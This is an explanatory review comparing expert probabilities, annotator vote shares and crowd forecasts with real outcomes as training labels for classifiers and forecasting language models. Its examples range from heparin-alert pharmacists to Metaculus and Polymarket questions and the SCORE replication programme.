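Nguyen and colleagues selected 377 snapshots from the records of 4,486 heart-surgery patients, and three clinical pharmacists reviewed every snapshot. Each pharmacist gave a score from 0 to 100 for how strongly the evidence indicated a risk of heparin-induced thrombocytopenia (HIT), and also said whether they strongly disagreed, weakly disagreed, weakly agreed or strongly agreed with a HIT alert. Nguyen and colleagues treated the score as a probability and reduced the second answer to "agree" or "disagree" for the hard label. The models used 50 features, such as the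 latest platelet count and the time since the first dose of heparin.

Nguyen trained separate models for each pharmacist and tested how well they predicted that pharmacist's "agree" or "disagree" on other snapshots, repeating each test 100 times. The table shows the AUC averaged over the three pharmacists.

| Information used in training | 20 cases | 60 cases | 120 cases | 250 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
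| Agree or disagree only | 0.569 | 0.700 | 0.745 | 0.795 |
| Scores only, matched directly | 0.552 | 0.605 | 0.660 | 0.672 |
| Agree or disagree, plus scores in five bins with boundaries | 0.617 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.807 |
| Agree or disagree, plus order of scores | 0.654 | 0.741 | 0.778 | 0.811 |
| Agree or disagree, plus order of the four categories | 0.719 | 0.781 | 0.798 | 0.822 |

Adding the order of the scores raised the AUC by 0.085 with 20 cases but by only 0.016 with 250. The journal article, *Learning classification models with soft-label information* (Nguyen, Valizadegan and Hauskrecht, 2014), also reports the most improvement with few examples. The four categories helped most, making 120 cases about as useful as 250 with verdicts alone. The benefit also depended on the expert. For the third pharmacist, the order of the scores gave no statistically significant gain over a support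 vector machine trained on verdicts alone.

Fitting the classifier directly to the scores worked worse than ignoring them. Nguyen attributes this to inconsistent and poorly calibrated estimates. The third pharmacist's scores averaged 48 for alerts he or she agreed with and 39 for the others, with so much overlap that the scores were a poor guide to the verdicts. But the verdicts also depend on more than the risk of HIT. A pharmacist might reasonably agree with an alert at a 40% risk for one patient and reject one at 45% for another who would be harmed more by stopping heparin. Without outcomes, nobody can tell whether the scores were bad estimates of the risk.

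The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of ranking. The test was to predict verdicts, and the ranking models learned from both verdicts and scores, while the direct method had only the scores. The four categories had a further advantage because they came from the same question as the test labels. The experiment shows that a more detailed verdict helps a model imitate the person who gave it, but it doesn't show how direct matching would have done with the verdicts added.

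Nguyen's simulations were a better test because the true classes were known. Nguyen took five public datasets with a numerical result, such as the strength of concrete, rescaled the result to serve as a probability, and counted the top quarter of cases as positive. With accurate soft labels, direct matching beat training on hard labels on all five datasets and was the best method on two. When Nguyen multiplied each label by a random factor with a standard deviation of 30%, direct matching did worse than training on hard labels on some datasets. The ranking methods stayed ahead, but here too they could use the correct hard labels as well as the soft ones. The advantage of soft labels was largest when positive cases were rare.

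None of the pharmacist models was tested on whether patients had HIT. The three pharmacists agreed with 88, 53 and 106 of the 377 alerts, and only 36 alerts had the agreement of both the second and third pharmacists. A model could imitate any one of them perfectly and still miss many cases of the disease. A laboratory test can establish whether a patient has HIT. *A machine-learning model for reducing misdiagnosis in heparin-induced thrombocytopenia* describes models tested against a platelet assay, which found HIT in 119 of 1,393 suspected cases. Their AUC was 0.99, but this doesn't show how much better outcomes are than expert judgments as labels, because these models also had the result of an antibody test as an input.

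### Deliberately distorted labels

De Vries and Thierens measured the damage from bad labels directly in a simulation where the task was to estimate the centre of each of two overlapping groups. Accurate soft labels beat accurate hard labels at every sample size. When only the soft labels had random errors of about 10 points, the hard labels became better once there were around 50 cases.

The random errors probably did lasting harm because de Vries and Thierens set any label below 0 to 0 and any label above 1 to 1, which kept the errors from averaging out. If a true probability is 1%, errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and a floor at zero raise the average label to about 4.5%. The same effect helps pull averages of experts' probabilities toward 50%. In the simulation, hard labels gained a larger advantage when one class was rare, which fits this explanation.

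For their main experiments, de Vries and Thierens trained a model on each of the 17 real datasets and treated its answers as the truth. They then hid some of the features and calculated how probable each answer was given the rest. This gave them a correct soft label for every case, which they could then distort. Without distortion, ensembles trained on soft labels did significantly better than those trained on hard labels for three of four types of classifier. The soft-label ensembles also had the best AUC when the labels were distorted to mimic each of four human biases, at every strength tested.

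This doesn't prove that bias is harmless. The hard labels came from rounding the same distorted probabilities, so the experiment didn't compare biased experts with real outcomes. AUC also depends only on the order of cases. With two classes, the bias toward extreme numbers and the bias toward 50% both preserve that order, apart from some changes because the strength of the bias varied from case to case. The results were more even for the accuracy of the probabilities themselves, and hard-label ensembles sometimes did better when the original labels contained little uncertainty.

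None of the methods that discarded the least certain cases beat the study's ordinary hard-label ensemble on average.

De Vries and Thierens also used 717 urine cultures for which medical experts had recorded whether the patient had an infection and how confident they were. For most classifiers, soft and hard labels gave similar AUCs against the experts' verdicts. Soft labels produced probabilities much closer to the experts' stated confidence, but the data included no independent diagnosis to check that confidence against.

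*Learning From Biased Soft Labels* tests much larger errors. Its condition for learning the right class, described earlier, concerns how often the true class is missing from a label's top few classes and how often a wrong class appears there. To show how little a teacher's accuracy can matter, the researchers trained the teachers, which were image classifiers, to be bad at naming the right class. They penalised a teacher for ranking the true class first, but also for letting it drop out of the top three or four, and filled the other top places with randomly chosen wrong classes.

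These teachers were less than 30% accurate on CIFAR-10, yet their students reached about 90%, compared with 95.29% for training on the true labels. An earlier study of poor teachers had used targets that gave the true label nine-tenths of the weight, so the targets nearly revealed the answer. In these teachers' labels, the true class often wasn't the most probable one. But the wrong classes varied at random, so the true class still stood out across many similar images. For example, if the true class appears in half the labels and each wrong class in a tenth, the true class is five times as common as any other.

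In a related test on CIFAR-10, the researchers gave students sets of possible classes instead of a teacher's probabilities. Students were 93.98% accurate when the sets omitted the true class at a rate of 0.1 and included wrong classes at the same rate. Raising the first rate to 0.5 lowered accuracy to 91.94%, and raising the second to 0.5 instead lowered it to 85.11%.

Experts' mistakes are seldom spread so evenly. If physicians always list viral pneumonia next to bacterial pneumonia, no number of labels will teach a model to separate them. With only two classes, there is only one wrong answer for each case, and if errors are equally common in both directions, the condition just requires experts to be right more often than wrong. The bad teachers also differed from ignorant experts in a more basic way, because they had learned from the true labels and then obscured them. Their students could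 recover information the teachers already had, but this doesn't show that a model can recover what its experts never knew.

### Training on vote shares

When labels are vote shares, which model scores best can depend on what the models are tested against. Suppose annotators split 60–40 on each of a set of images, and the majority is right on 90% of them. A model that predicts 60% for the majority's answer will score best against the individual votes, and one that predicts nearly 100% will score best against the majority label. But a model that predicts 90% will score best against what the images actually show. Agreement with annotators shows how well a model reproduces their spread of answers, so testing its accuracy requires the actual outcomes.

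In an influential early case from 2019, Joshua Peterson and colleagues trained neural networks to classify images using the spread of people's answers about each image. According to de Vries and Thierens, this improved the networks' performance on new data.

Singh and colleagues have since compared training on vote shares with training on majority labels, using three datasets. Annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another in ChaosNLI and how polite a message is in POPQUORN. The third dataset consists of CIFAR-10 photographs, chosen to include many that divided annotators. To isolate the effect of the labels, the researchers kept the large pretrained models fixed and trained only a small network on top, ten times for each type of label. In the table, accuracy means agreement with the majority answer, and divergence means Kullback–Leibler divergence from the vote shares, where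 lower is better.

| Dataset | Annotators per item | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, vote shares | Divergence, hard labels | Divergence, vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

The accuracy gain was statistically significant only on ChaosNLI, but the reduction in divergence was significant on all three datasets. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction of 32%, but their own figures of 13%, 16% and 32% average about 20%. Some reduction was to be expected, since training on vote shares minimises this same divergence.

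The models trained on vote shares were also more uncertain about the items that divided people. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between the model's uncertainty and the annotators' rose from 0.130 to 0.284. This correlation is still weak, so the models often failed to identify which sentences people would disagree about.

Vote shares can also label parts of an image. Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2025), in *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*, used 1,015 images of prostate tissue. Gleason grading assigns cancer to pattern 3, 4 or 5 according to how far its glands have lost their normal structure. For each image, three pathologists from an international team of 54 marked the features they saw, and the label for each pixel was the distribution of their answers. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement,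 ranged from 0.23 to 1.00 within the groups of three for the Gleason patterns.

The model learned to recognise features such as poorly formed glands, which determine the Gleason pattern. Its Dice score, which measures overlap with the pathologists' markings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.713, compared with 0.691 for a model trained directly on the patterns. This comparison supports training on detailed features but does not test whether soft labels beat hard ones. The test again measured agreement with pathologists, who had all seen an earlier consensus grade for each image. Seeing that grade probably made them agree more than they otherwise would have, although they were free to depart from it.

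### Whether the annotators' answers are the truth

Singh and colleagues claim that the distribution of annotators' answers is itself the ground truth, which is more convincing for politeness than for diagnosis. One test for other cases is whether further information could settle the disagreement. If two people disagree about whether a blurry photograph shows a cat or a dog, a sharper photograph would settle it, so the claim fails for the photographs, though Singh and colleagues include them. It holds for much of ChaosNLI, where two people can read the same sentence differently and there may be nothing left to discover except how others would read it.

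Even for politeness, the distribution of answers depends on whose answers are counted. Singh and colleagues cite evidence from POPQUORN that annotators' demographics influence their ratings, so a different group could produce a different distribution. A handful of votes also gives only a rough estimate of any group's opinion. If a population is evenly split, the vote share among seven randomly chosen members will typically differ from 50% by about 19 points, compared with 5 points for a hundred members. Even if the population's distribution is the correct target, the shares observed with 6.7 annotators per message are noisy estimates of it.

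Testing a model against its annotators on matters of fact hides the errors that the annotators share. If every physician on a panel overestimates the risk of pneumonia, a model that reproduces their answers exactly gets a perfect score.

Many medical labels depend on both fact and convention. *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* gives the example of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors once treated sepsis as either present or absent but now see it as a spectrum. Its definition has also changed over time, so a label can become outdated even if the patient has not changed.

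Gleason grades are similar. Professional bodies have revised the rules, and the old patterns 1 and 2 are now part of pattern 3. When pathologists who know the rules still disagree about a borderline gland, it may have no single correct grade, and their vote share is a sensible target. But doctors use the grade to judge how aggressive a cancer is, and patients' later records can show whether it spread. A gland that splits pathologists evenly between patterns 3 and 4 might behave like either one or something in between. Finding out which requires following patients, even if a model matches the pathologists closely.

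## Training forecasting models on human forecasts or on outcomes

Many resolved questions on forecasting websites have both a human probability and an outcome, so researchers can train language models on either one and compare the results. On prediction markets such as Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. Metaculus asks its users for probabilities and combines them into a crowd forecast. In the most direct comparison so far, which used thousands of resolved questions, models trained on crowd forecasts were about as accurate as models trained on outcomes.

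### Coin flips in place of probabilities

Levy's Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2025), used school arithmetic to measure how much the randomness of outcomes slows learning. Levy selected word problems with answers between 25 and 75 and trained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, in three ways. The first version earned more reward the closer its answer was to the correct one. For the second, Levy replaced the correct answer with a random target of either 100 or 0, using the answer as the percentage chance of 100. A problem whose answer was 40 therefore had a 40% chance of getting the target 100. The third version earned rewards only for writing its answer in the right format.

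The model trained on correct answers solved about 75% of the problems. The model trained on coin flips solved about 65% after 512 examples, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs. The model that learned only the format solved 67.5%, so the coin flips appear to have slightly reduced accuracy.

Noise in the outcomes should not cause this by itself, because outcomes are right on average and, by the break-even formula, their errors shrink as cases accumulate. A more likely cause is the training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It has the model answer the same question several times, scores each answer, and makes the above-average answers more likely. The original version also divides each answer's advantage (its score minus the group's average) by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which causes problems when outcomes are random.

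Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model's answers cluster around 70%. Under the Brier score, each push on the model is proportional to the distance between its answers and the outcome. The push is proportional to 0.3 upward if the event happens and 0.7 downward if it doesn't. The average pushes are 0.7 × 0.3 up and 0.3 × 0.7 down, so they cancel and the model stays at 70%. Dividing by the standard deviation makes every push equally strong, so the model is pushed up 70% of the time and down 30%, and it drifts toward 100%.

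*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) reports that language models trained with GRPO to predict random yes-or-no outcomes became overconfident. PPO and RLOO produced well-calibrated models with the same logarithmic reward, and the difference came from GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. This division does little harm when the target is a probability, because every update then moves the prediction toward that probability.

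Levy's experiment therefore put the coin flips at a disadvantage. On a problem whose answer is 60, the method would have pushed the model toward 100. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets not removing the division and writes that keeping it weakens the thesis's outcome-based results.

Levy also tried training on the outcomes of real questions from Metaculus and another platform, Manifold, while letting the models read old versions of Wikipedia articles. The models ended up answering 50% to every question, which Levy attributes to noise. Dividing by the standard deviation can't explain this failure by itself, since it pushes predictions toward 0% or 100%.

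### Market prices as labels

Levy had more success training on prices from the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading. Each question came with a short news summary written by another AI system, and the model earned a higher reward when its forecast had lower cross-entropy with the current price. Levy trained each size of Qwen twice and used the last 128 questions of each run as the test. The table shows the average loss against market prices, where lower is better.

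| Model | Loss before training | Loss after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 1.661 | 0.415 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 0.975 | 0.305 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.995 | 0.406 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not trained for this | 0.62 | – |

The small models learned to predict market prices better than a much larger one. But Levy scored them against the same kind of prices they had trained on, so the scores don't reflect any mistakes in the prices. The table also doesn't include a model trained on outcomes. The results show that prices are easy to learn from, but not that training on them produces better forecasts of events.

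The trained models did about equally well whatever their size, which suggests that the news summaries limited their performance. One summary wrongly implied that a market on the ceasefire between Israel and Iran had resolved "yes", and the trained model answered 100% when the market stood at 0.6%. When Levy supplied longer summaries, Claude improved much more than the small models. A few summaries contained the market price or a figure close to it, but Levy calculates that this could have changed the gaps in the table by at most about 0.04.

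### Crowd forecasts and outcomes in one loss

Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) made a better comparison in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, testing their models against outcomes. They collected 11,355 resolved questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. The 7,824 training questions resolved before April 2025, and the 1,614 test questions resolved between August 2025 and January 2026.

Their system, the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, adjusts another model's forecasts. A large language model such as Claude Sonnet 4 first gives a probability. A small language model then takes the question and that probability and produces a distribution over possible probabilities. The distribution is a mixture of five Beta distributions, which are flexible curves between 0 and 1. Its mean, p, is the corrected forecast, and its width indicates how uncertain that forecast is.

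The training loss has two parts:

loss = [−y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)] + KL(h ‖ f)

The first part of the loss is the usual cross-entropy with the outcome y. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between h, a histogram of human forecasts, and f, the system's distribution. The system can't learn from outcomes alone how wide its distribution should be. For example, the Beta distributions with parameters (30, 20) and (3, 2) both have a mean of 0.6, so they have the same cross-entropy on any outcome, although the second is much wider.

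Dai and colleagues then removed each part of the loss in turn.

| Training target | Brier score, Claude Sonnet 4 | AUC | Brier score, Llama 3.3 70B | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | 0.127 | 0.729 | 0.138 | 0.667 |
| Human forecasts only | 0.125 | 0.744 | 0.137 | 0.684 |
| Both, equally weighted | 0.126 | 0.744 | 0.136 | 0.679 |

The differences in Brier score were no larger than the variation between runs. Training on human forecasts gave a slightly higher AUC with both language models, but for Claude this difference was also about as large as the variation between runs. With nearly 8,000 outcomes available, the choice of training target made little difference to accuracy.

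All these scores look more impressive than they are because 83% of the test questions resolved "no". Predicting a 17% chance of "yes" every time would have scored 0.141, better than the 0.146 of Claude's unadjusted forecasts. Much of what the calibrator learned may be that most of these questions resolve "no" and that Claude is overconfident. Platt scaling, a standard correction with two adjustable numbers, lowered Claude's score to 0.129 when fitted to the outcomes of the validation questions.

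### Late information in the crowd's forecasts

The human forecasts in this comparison contained information about the outcome that a developer's forecasts would lack when outcomes are missing. For Polymarket, the histogram covers prices from the market's opening to its close. If a market stands at 40% for a month and then rises to 97% because the event has nearly happened, the histogram includes the 97%.

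The language models had no such information. Their prompt gave the question, its rules and the dates, but no news. The crowd's Brier score on the test questions was 0.061, about half the best model's. This gap is therefore weak evidence about whether people forecast better than models given the same information. The crowd's score also doesn't show how good its forecasts were when the questions opened.

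*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing each model with two market prices, the final one and the last one recorded before the model's training data ended. A similar precaution would make Dai and colleagues' comparison of labels more informative. One model could learn from the price on the day each question opened and another from the outcome, with both tested on later outcomes. Without such a test, Dai and colleagues' result supports training on crowd forecasts collected throughout the time a question is open, but not necessarily on early forecasts.

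### Deliberately corrupted forecasts

Dai and colleagues also degraded the human forecasts in the training data to test how much worse the calibrator would perform. Each cell in the table gives the result with Claude Sonnet 4, then with Llama 3.3 70B. Accuracy is the share of questions where the forecast was on the correct side of 50%. Calibration error is the average gap, across groups of similar forecasts, between the forecasts and how often the events happened.

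| Change to the human forecasts | Brier score | Accuracy | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.126 / 0.136 | 0.836 / 0.830 | 0.744 / 0.679 | 0.036 / 0.060 |
| A quarter replaced with random numbers | 0.131 / 0.144 | 0.836 / 0.826 | 0.740 / 0.672 | 0.084 / 0.107 |
| Half replaced with random numbers | 0.144 / 0.155 | 0.833 / 0.824 | 0.728 / 0.673 | 0.138 / 0.150 |
| Pulled halfway to 50% | 0.157 / 0.170 | 0.838 / 0.821 | 0.733 / 0.672 | 0.174 / 0.190 |
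| Pushed 1.5 times as far from 50% | 0.125 / 0.134 | 0.833 / 0.828 | 0.745 / 0.684 | 0.032 / 0.030 |
| Lowered by 10 points | 0.125 / 0.134 | 0.835 / 0.829 | 0.740 / 0.678 | 0.030 / 0.035 |
| Raised by 10 points | 0.137 / 0.148 | 0.829 / 0.821 | 0.739 / 0.674 | 0.109 / 0.125 |
| No human forecasts, outcomes only | 0.127 / 0.138 | 0.834 / 0.815 | 0.729 / 0.667 | 0.030 / 0.049 |

Pulling the forecasts halfway to 50% did the most damage. It raised the Brier score with Claude from 0.126 to 0.157, which is worse than predicting 17% for every question. The AUC fell only from 0.744 to 0.733. The distortion turns 10% into 30% and 20% into 35%, so the questions stay in the same order. A developer who checked only the AUC or the accuracy would hardly notice how much worse the probabilities had become.

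The increase in error is close to what would be expected from the bias alone. Moving an average forecast of 17% halfway to 50% gives 33.5%, which is 16.5 points too high, and the measured calibration error was 17.4 points. A bias of 0.165 adds its square, 0.027, to the Brier score, which accounts for most of the measured increase of 0.031. By the same calculation, raising the forecasts by 10 points should add about 0.01, and it added 0.011.

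Replacing half of the forecasts with random numbers also did harm. The random numbers averaged 50%, far above the true frequency, so besides adding noise they pulled the labels toward 50%, an error that does not average out.

The corrupted runs seem to have kept the true outcomes in the loss, since the uncorrupted run has the same scores as the run with both targets. If so, thousands of correct outcomes did little to counteract the biased forecasts, even though the two parts of the loss had equal weight. This can happen because the loss penalises the system heavily for moving away from a narrow histogram, while a single outcome has only a weak influence. A developer who adds outcomes to biased human forecasts therefore can't assume that the outcomes will correct the bias.

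Two of the distortions seemed to help. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the test set, where 83% of questions resolved "no". Pushing forecasts away from 50% and subtracting 10 points both turn a 30% forecast into 20%, and both move most forecasts toward "no". If the undistorted system's forecasts were a little too high on average, either change would cancel some of that error. Subtracting 10 points would make forecasts worse on a set of questions that mostly resolved "yes".

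With Claude, the improvement was only 0.001, well within the variation between runs. Some of the gain from making forecasts more extreme may also be real, because averages of human forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. But the experiment gives no reason to prefer overconfident experts.

### Models trained only on outcomes

Levy's failure with outcomes is not typical. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on the outcomes of 5,120 questions, without human forecasts. An automated system wrote each question from news published before a cutoff date, and a second language model with access to later news determined what had happened. They used GRPO with the logarithmic score as the reward, but did not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards.

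On 293 Metaculus questions, training lowered the Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 and the calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104. An untrained model from the same family with about seven times as many parameters had a Brier score of 0.211. On 500 automatically written questions, training lowered the Brier score from 0.243 to 0.198. So a few thousand outcomes are enough to improve a capable model considerably, at least on questions that resolve within days or weeks.

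Outcomes can also be more informative if a question has more than two possible answers. A model that reasons badly about a yes-or-no question still has a good chance of picking the right answer, and training then reinforces the bad reasoning. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, generated questions that are much harder to answer correctly by luck, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by a certain date. They started with about 248,000 news articles and kept about 52,000 questions.

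More than 40% of the questions selected for the dataset contained the answer in their text. Training on unfiltered questions made the model worse, while training with these leaks removed improved it. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than training on 30,000 with only the leaks removed.

Their model, OpenForecaster, names an answer and gives the probability q that it is right. The reward adds 1 for a correct answer to a version of the Brier score:

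- 1 + 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is correct
- −q² if it is wrong.

Reporting q honestly still maximizes the expected reward, because the extra 1 doesn't depend on q. Without the extra 1, guessing on hard questions added little reward. An answer with a 5% chance of being right, reported with 5% confidence, has an expected reward of 0.0025, compared with 0 for answering "unknown" with zero confidence. The extra 1 raises the expected reward for guessing to 0.0525. Models trained on the Brier score alone answered "unknown" about 40% of the time, and the combined reward reduced this to about 4%. Rewarding only correct answers produced even worse probabilities, and those models scored lower than if they had always reported zero confidence.

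OpenForecaster has 8 billion parameters, but it had a better Brier score on 302 new questions than GPT-OSS-120B, an open model 15 times its size. Training on open-ended questions alone did not improve its forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so Chandak and colleagues added 2,000 resolved yes-or-no questions to the training data.

Dai and colleagues ran both outcome-trained models on their own test questions. The table compares the models' Brier scores with those of the calibrator applied to the same base models.

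| Base model | Untrained | Trained on outcomes by reinforcement learning | Calibrator, outcomes only | Calibrator, outcomes and human forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 0.137 (Future-as-Label) | 0.135 | 0.133 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.157 (OpenForecaster) | 0.138 | 0.137 |

The calibrators did better, but human forecasts can't be the main reason, since calibrators trained only on outcomes did nearly as well. The calibrators also had the advantage of training on thousands of questions from the same two websites, data that reflected how often such questions resolve "no". On 3,208 questions from a third website, Kalshi, the calibrator trained on both targets still beat the corresponding outcome-trained models, scoring 0.228 against 0.258 in one comparison and 0.235 against 0.244 in the other.

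Outcomes do much worse as a training target when there are few of them. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) used 84 markets to train models to predict how a market would resolve from its trading history. None of the models beat the latest market price on the Brier or logarithmic score. The result is imprecise because there were only 18 test markets, but it fits the expectation that a good crowd's probability is hard to improve on with few outcomes.

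### An early mixed target

In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used both human forecasts and outcomes to train a forecasting model. Their system searched for news and produced several forecasts for each training question, each with written reasoning. They kept a forecast only if it had a better Brier score than the crowd's forecast and was within 15 percentage points of it. They then averaged each remaining forecast with the crowd's and trained GPT-4 to reproduce the reasoning and the averaged number.

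If the crowd forecast was 60%, the model's forecast was 72% and the event happened, the training target was 66%, the average of the two. Outcomes determined which forecasts were kept, and averaging kept the targets from moving too far from the crowd forecasts.

This restraint was necessary because selecting forecasts by their outcomes encourages overconfidence. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening and the crowd forecasts 60%. If the event happens, only forecasts above 60% are kept, and if it doesn't, only those below. If the kept forecasts are equally far from the crowd's in both cases, the average target is above 60%, because the event happens more often than not. GRPO's equally strong pushes cause the same problem. The 15-point limit and the averaging keep every target within 7.5 points of the crowd's forecast, so the average target in this example is at most 61.5%.

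The complete system had a Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the crowd and 0.186 for the system without the fine-tuned model. Although the system was clearly less accurate than the crowd, averaging their forecasts, with four times as much weight on the crowd's, gave a score of 0.146, which was slightly better than the crowd's alone.

### Later forecasts as a stand-in for late outcomes

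A developer who can't wait for an outcome can train a model on a forecast made later, when more is known. The computer scientist Richard Sutton described this idea in 1988 as *temporal-difference learning*. Suppose a model predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. Ordinary training corrects all the predictions on Saturday, once the outcome is known. Temporal-difference learning moves Monday's prediction toward Tuesday's as soon as Tuesday's is available.

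The method relies on the fact that good forecasts don't change in a predictable direction. If a well-informed forecaster says 50% today, tomorrow's forecast may be 80% or 20%, but it should average 50%. A later forecast is therefore an unbiased label for an earlier one. It also varies less than the outcome because chance events after the later forecast don't affect it.

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses when a forecast or an outcome is the better training label. In its example, a space launch depends on an earlier test that has a 50% chance of success. The launch has an 80% chance of success after a good test and 20% after a bad one, so its true chance at the start is 50%. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 around this value. A correct forecast made after the test is either 80% or 20%, so its variance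 is 0.09, and one such forecast is worth about 2.8 outcomes as a training label.

The early market price may be biased. If traders overestimate the chance of a good test, putting it at 60%, the early price is 56%, which is six points too high. The price after the test doesn't have this bias, because everyone then knows how the test went. The early price is the best of the three labels with fewer than 25 similar launches, after which the later price is better. Outcomes become better than the early price at about 70 launches, but they become better than the later price only if it is biased too. If that bias is two points, this happens after 400 launches.

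Later forecasts could be especially useful for questions with distant deadlines, such as the LEAP panel's questions about AI in 2030 and 2040. Before its deadline, a question about whether something will happen can only resolve "yes", but next year's forecasts will also cover the unresolved questions. Lee and colleagues add that later forecasts can provide labels for questions that never get a precise answer, such as whether ChatGPT has been good for English teaching.

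The later forecast can also come from a model, but that model must have newer information, because a model trained on its own forecasts from the same date learns nothing about the event. The method also does not remove errors that persist over time. If a panel overestimates the speed of AI progress both this year and next, moving this year's forecasts toward next year's will preserve the error until outcomes begin to contradict it.

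Market prices sometimes move predictably, which forecasts shouldn't do. If prices tend to overreact to news and then correct, a developer should train on a price from after the correction. The developer can estimate how long the correction takes from past questions with known outcomes.

The histograms in Dai and colleagues' experiment resemble this kind of label. They mix early prices with later ones, so they combine a crowd's first estimate with much of the information that arrived afterward. This may be why training on human forecasts alone worked as well as training on outcomes.

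### How AI forecasters compare with people in late 2026

By late 2026, the best AI forecasters match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions that resolve within months. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of leading AI systems. A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the people did better. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every AI system in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

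Results on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, support the same conclusion. The institute's earlier report, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, gave the best model's Brier score as 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from forecasting platforms.

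Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare forecasts on different questions, which it acknowledges becomes less reliable over time. This objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus tournaments, where people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season.

ForecastBench also gives forecasters the current market price on its market questions. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested did worse than that price and that none reliably beat it. Equal scores between humans and AIs on these questions therefore partly reflect how hard it is for either to improve on the price.

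Human forecasts can teach a small or weak model a great deal. But a leading model trained to imitate a crowd no more accurate than itself could lose whatever it does better than the crowd. For such a model, it would make more sense to use the crowd's forecast as an additional input or to average it with the model's own, which reduces errors that the two don't share.

These results cover only some kinds of question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concludes that AI systems equal or beat top human forecasters on traditional forecasting questions, but nobody yet knows how quickly this advantage fades on other kinds. Short tournaments don't test long-range judgment. They also don't test a physician's estimate for a patient she has examined, which draws on evidence that no news search would find. Human probabilities are most valuable as labels when people have information that the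 model lacks.

Human forecasts are also becoming harder to separate from AI forecasts. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reported in August that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament they enter alongside people. A developer who collects crowd forecasts from such a tournament may therefore be training partly on other models' outputs, including any errors those models share. To get independent human judgments, the developer would have to know who made each forecast and whether that person had first seen an AI system's answer.

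## Checking and correcting expert labels with a few known outcomes

The repliCATS forecasts belong to a larger programme, SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence). DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, launched it in 2019 to find a quick way to judge whether published findings in the social sciences would hold up. Experts gave replication probabilities for about 3,000 claims, other researchers repeated a small fraction of the studies, and three teams built AI systems to predict the experts' assessments. Judged against the few known outcomes, the experts' forecasts were informative but the AI systems' forecasts were not.

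### The SCORE programme

The repliCATS project collected forecasts using the IDEA protocol, while Replication Markets collected them through surveys followed by prediction markets. Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Markets*, expected about 100 replications with newly collected data and about 150 with existing data, so most of the markets would never pay out.

*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) compares forecasts from Replication Markets and repliCATS with the results of 37 replications. The median AUC was 0.76 for each group, and median accuracy was 73% for Replication Markets and 68% for repliCATS. With only 37 cases, 73% accuracy is compatible with a true figure from about 57% to 85%. The New York Times (2026) reports that the experts were right about three-quarters of the time on 132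 replications, which would narrow the range to about 67–82%.

About half of the replications succeeded. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tested 274 claims from 164 papers. For 151 of the claims (55%), the new result was statistically significant and followed the original pattern. The rate is 49% when each paper has equal weight. The median effect size, expressed as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

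Tyner and colleagues compared 13 definitions of a successful replication and found success rates from 29% to 75%, depending on the definition. Expert labels that average 50% could therefore be unbiased under one definition and more than 20 points off under another. Checking labels against known outcomes is valid only if the outcomes are scored with the definition the experts had in mind.

The three AI systems drew on features of the papers, networks of related facts, the structure of the papers' arguments, and simulated markets in which software agents trade. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems matched the spread of human judgments modestly well but failed to separate claims that replicated from those that did not.

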